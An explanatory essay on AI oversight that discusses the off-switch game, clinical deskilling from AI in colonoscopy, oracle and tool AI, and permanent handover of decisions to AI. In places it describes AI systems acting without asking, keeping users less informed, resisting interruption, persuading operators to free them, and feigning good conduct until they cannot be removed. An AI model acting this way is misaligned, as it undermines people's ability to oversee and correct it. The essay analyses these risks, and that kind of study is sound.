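In the off-switch game, the person knows everything she needs to judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't, while keeping their goals identical. The paper finds that the machine may then have good reason not to defer, even to someone who reasons perfectly.

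In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero.

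| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks permission but can't tell her which code it has. On version 1.0 she would lose 1 on average by saying yes, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she would gain 2 on average, so she agrees. The average result over all four cases is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Whenever it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The results are +3, −1, 0 and +5, or 1.75 on average. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always ask, and they would average 2.

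Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer to the person without loss if she has all of its information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all of hers. However, giving her more information does not always make the machine defer more, as a second version of the example shows. This version has three equally likely systems and two equally likely types of code.

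| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the two do best when the assistant always asks. She refuses on version 1 and agrees on version 2, and they average 1. If she can see the whole number, they do best when the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, and they average 1.33. Her extra knowledge helps most with code B, where the right answer differs between 1.0 and 1.1. By asking only about code B, the assistant tells her which code it has.

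Better communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues show that in some games, giving the assistant one more possible message to send changes it from always asking to almost never asking. They also consider a person who doesn't infer anything from being asked. Giving her more information can make the result worse, so even an assistant that shares her goals could have a reason to keep her less informed.

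These results are uncomfortable for someone unsure of the assistant's goals, because a friendly assistant that runs code without asking looks just like an unfriendly one. In the first example, insisting that the assistant always ask would lower her average payoff by 0.75 if it is friendly. If an unfriendly assistant that could act without asking would lower her payoff by 20, then by the rule for following uncertain advisors, she should let the assistant act without asking only if she is more than 96% sure that it is friendly. Garber and colleagues show what is best when both sides have the same goals. Someone who doubts that they do may sensibly accept a lower average payoff in exchange for a switch that always works.

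### Losing the skill to take over

The right to take a decision back is of little use to someone who can no longer make it well. Colonoscopy is useful for studying this loss of skill because doctors' performance has a standard measure, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software for spotting growths. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months or so before the software arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each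 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The assisted rate was also lower than the rate before the software arrived, though that difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for patients' characteristics and other factors. The software seems to help only if you compare just the last two rows. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it.

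There are other possible explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. According to Budzyń and colleagues, the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The two periods may therefore differ in patients as well as workload.

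The statistical adjustments helped with some of these problems, and allowing for patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate. But Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had been unusually lucky in the first period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The low assisted rate doesn't distinguish between a loss of skill and a heavier workload, since either could have lowered detection with the software on as well as off.

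Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. Adjusting for differences between patients removed most of the gap between the inexperienced doctors' rates before and after AI, so they had neither gained nor lost much lasting skill.

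The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the software is gone. Their results are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate loss, partly because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI, and treats that evidence as an early signal. Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

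In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a fall in unassisted performance isn't always harmful. If a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors can focus on other things, such as examining areas that are hard to see. They think the decline becomes dangerous if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is unavailable or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

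Such practice lowers the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised that rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the real benefit is that large, switching the software off for one examination in ten lowers the average rate by about 0.8 points. If doctors' loss of skill has inflated the trial results, the reduction is smaller and the practice is more important.

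A person who has lost her skill also has less reason to leave a bad advisor. The patient in the earlier example, who was right 60% of the time on her own, did better by following her doctor as long as the chance that he was hostile was below 33%. If she relied on him until her own accuracy fell to 50%, that limit would rise to 44%. If the chance were between 33% and 44%, she would now do better to stay with a doctor she should once have left, although he had done nothing to earn more trust.

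A machine in the off-switch game would also respond to her decline. If it were 80% sure of its plans, it would consult her when she was wrong 10% of the time but stop once she was wrong more than 20% of the time. She would then get even less practice.

### Machines that answer and machines that act

One way to keep both the skill and the decision is to use machines that only give advice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle answers questions, so it only gives advice. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, so it has authority over one task at a time. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without further instructions, so it has full authority with no end date.

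A genie looks safer than a sovereign because a person who dislikes the result can give a new command, but she can do so only if the genie lets itself be interrupted. While carrying out the first command, the genie may have the same reason to prevent interference as the machine that had to fetch the coffee.

Even an oracle can do harm, because people act on what it tells them. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle might persuade its operators to give it more freedom, or recommend a plan whose harmful effects they can't see. Physical barriers don't prevent either of these, because an oracle is useful only if its answers reach people.

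An oracle can also influence events by predicting them. Suppose a widely trusted oracle forecasts whether a struggling bank will fail. If it predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so rewarding the oracle for accuracy doesn't determine which one it gives, and its forecast in effect decides what happens to the bank.

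The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that machines limited to advice will lose out to machines that act, because people are slow and a company that has to approve each step will fall behind one that doesn't. He also expected machines that act to become more intelligent, because they can learn which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power.

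Suppose a firm's machine can make 1,000 small decisions a day, each worth 1. If it only advises, an employee can review 20 recommendations a day and raise the value of each to 1.5. The firm earns 1,000 a day if the machine acts and 30 if it advises. Even if the machine made one mistake a day that cost the firm 900, the firm would still earn more by letting it act. If other people bore the cost of the mistakes, the firm would have even less reason to keep the employee in charge.

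Events since 2016 fit the part of Branwen's argument about speed. Employees at Anthropic, for instance, already use monitoring tools because reading everything their AI agents produce would take too long. But that doesn't show that human review will be too slow for every decision. Surgery or a merger involves few decisions, and each matters enough to justify an hour of human review.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Branwen in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019). He accepted that nobody knew how to build a safe oracle, but he thought competition was a weak reason not to try. He argued that an oracle doesn't have to compete with acting machines forever. If people had a safe oracle, they could ask it how to build a safe machine that acts.

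Byrnes's proposal needs the oracle to arrive early enough for people to use its answer before less careful developers build acting machines of their own. It also relies heavily on one answer, the design for a safe acting machine, which is much harder to check than a chess move and may be the most consequential advice anyone ever asks for. A hostile oracle would have more to gain by lying about this question than about any earlier one. People would therefore need a way to verify the design, or at least several independently built oracles to criticise it.

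### Handing over for good

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in June 2026 for eventually handing decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics. The off-switch example shows when that could be an improvement. Suppose the stakes were the same as before, such an AI were right about 90% of moral questions, and the people who could overrule it misjudged its plans 30% of the time. Letting the AI act would be worth 8 per decision, and letting the people decide would be worth 6.

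History gives some reason to think that people can often be wrong about moral questions. An off switch also protects the people who control it, and they may not be the ones who most need protection. Many societies defended slavery with great confidence, and if slaveholders had held a permanent veto over an AI's decisions, they would probably have used it to keep their slaves.

This is an argument for letting AIs decide, but it doesn't yet show that the handover should be permanent. The café owner's case suggests a reason for permanence, since she kept her promise when the losses were small and broke it when the loss was large. People might likewise leave an AI's ethical decisions alone until one required a serious sacrifice from them. If those are the decisions on which its judgement would help most, people who can take back its authority may do so when it would be most useful.

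On the other hand, people can correct a mistake about whom to trust by withdrawing authority. Suppose that over 50 years, an AI with good aims would add 1 unit of value a year and one with bad aims would destroy 5 units a year. A permanent handover is worthwhile only if the chance of good aims is above 83%. If people find out after one year which kind of AI they have, and can then take the decision back, the chance only has to be above 9%.

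That comparison is too favourable to the reversible handover, because it assumes that a bad AI would reveal itself within a year. The AI might instead behave well until people gave up the power to remove it, like the hostile advisor that stays honest until the stakes are large enough. Decades of good conduct while people could still switch it off would then be weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

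Ethical judgement is also unusually hard to score, because no outcome will settle how much animal suffering should count against human interests. People could instead ask the AI to explain its reasoning and see whether they come to agree. They would get much of the benefit of its reflection and still make the decision themselves, though they might agree only because the AI is persuasive.

Waiting before a permanent handover can be worth a long delay. Suppose the handover would add 1 unit of value a year over the next 1,000 years if the AI has good aims, and subtract 1 a year if it has bad ones. With a 90% chance of good aims, handing over now is worth 900 − 100 = 800. If ten more years of research would raise the chance to 95%, handing over then would be worth 0.95 × 990 − 0.05 × 990 = 891. Even a 110-year delay would be worthwhile for that increase.

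The calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong during the delay. If Branwen is right about competition, a government or company that waits may lose its influence to one that doesn't, and the handover will happen anyway on worse terms. People may also do great harm to each other while they are still in charge. These are reasons to shorten the delay, but also for rivals to agree on a common pace, so that none has to hand over early for fear of the others.

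People could also lose the ability to take decisions back without choosing to give it up. Each year they might let machines make a few more decisions, get less practice at deciding for themselves, and depend more on systems that run too fast for them to follow. They would keep the formal right to intervene, but using it would do more and more damage.

One precaution is to grant authority for a fixed term, such as five years. If people do nothing, the authority lapses and the decision returns to them, whereas a right to revoke requires them to notice a problem and act. They would still need someone able to take over. And given how readily people approve what AI systems propose, they might renew the authority each time without much thought.
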